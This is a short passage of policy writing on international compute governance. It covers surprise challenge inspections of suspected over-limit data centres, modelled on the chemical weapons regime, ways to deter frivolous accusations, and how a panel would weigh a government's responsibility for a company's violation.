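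States may also want to start an investigation themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting them request surprise inspections of facilities they suspect of exceeding compute limits. Its model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose member states can request a challenge inspection when they suspect a breach. A state could misuse this right to look inside a competitor's data centre. To discourage that, an agreement could require the accuser to submit its evidence to the panel first, use inspectors from other countries, and charge the accuser for the disruption if the request proves frivolous. But if the charge were too high, small states might not report well-founded suspicions.

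The panel also has to decide whom to blame. If a company broke the rules, its government may have ordered the violation, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Under the reporting duties that Baker and colleagues propose, a government that reported the company promptly would have some evidence of its own innocence. A government that kept quiet about a 45-megawatt site on its own power grid would have a weaker claim to innocence.
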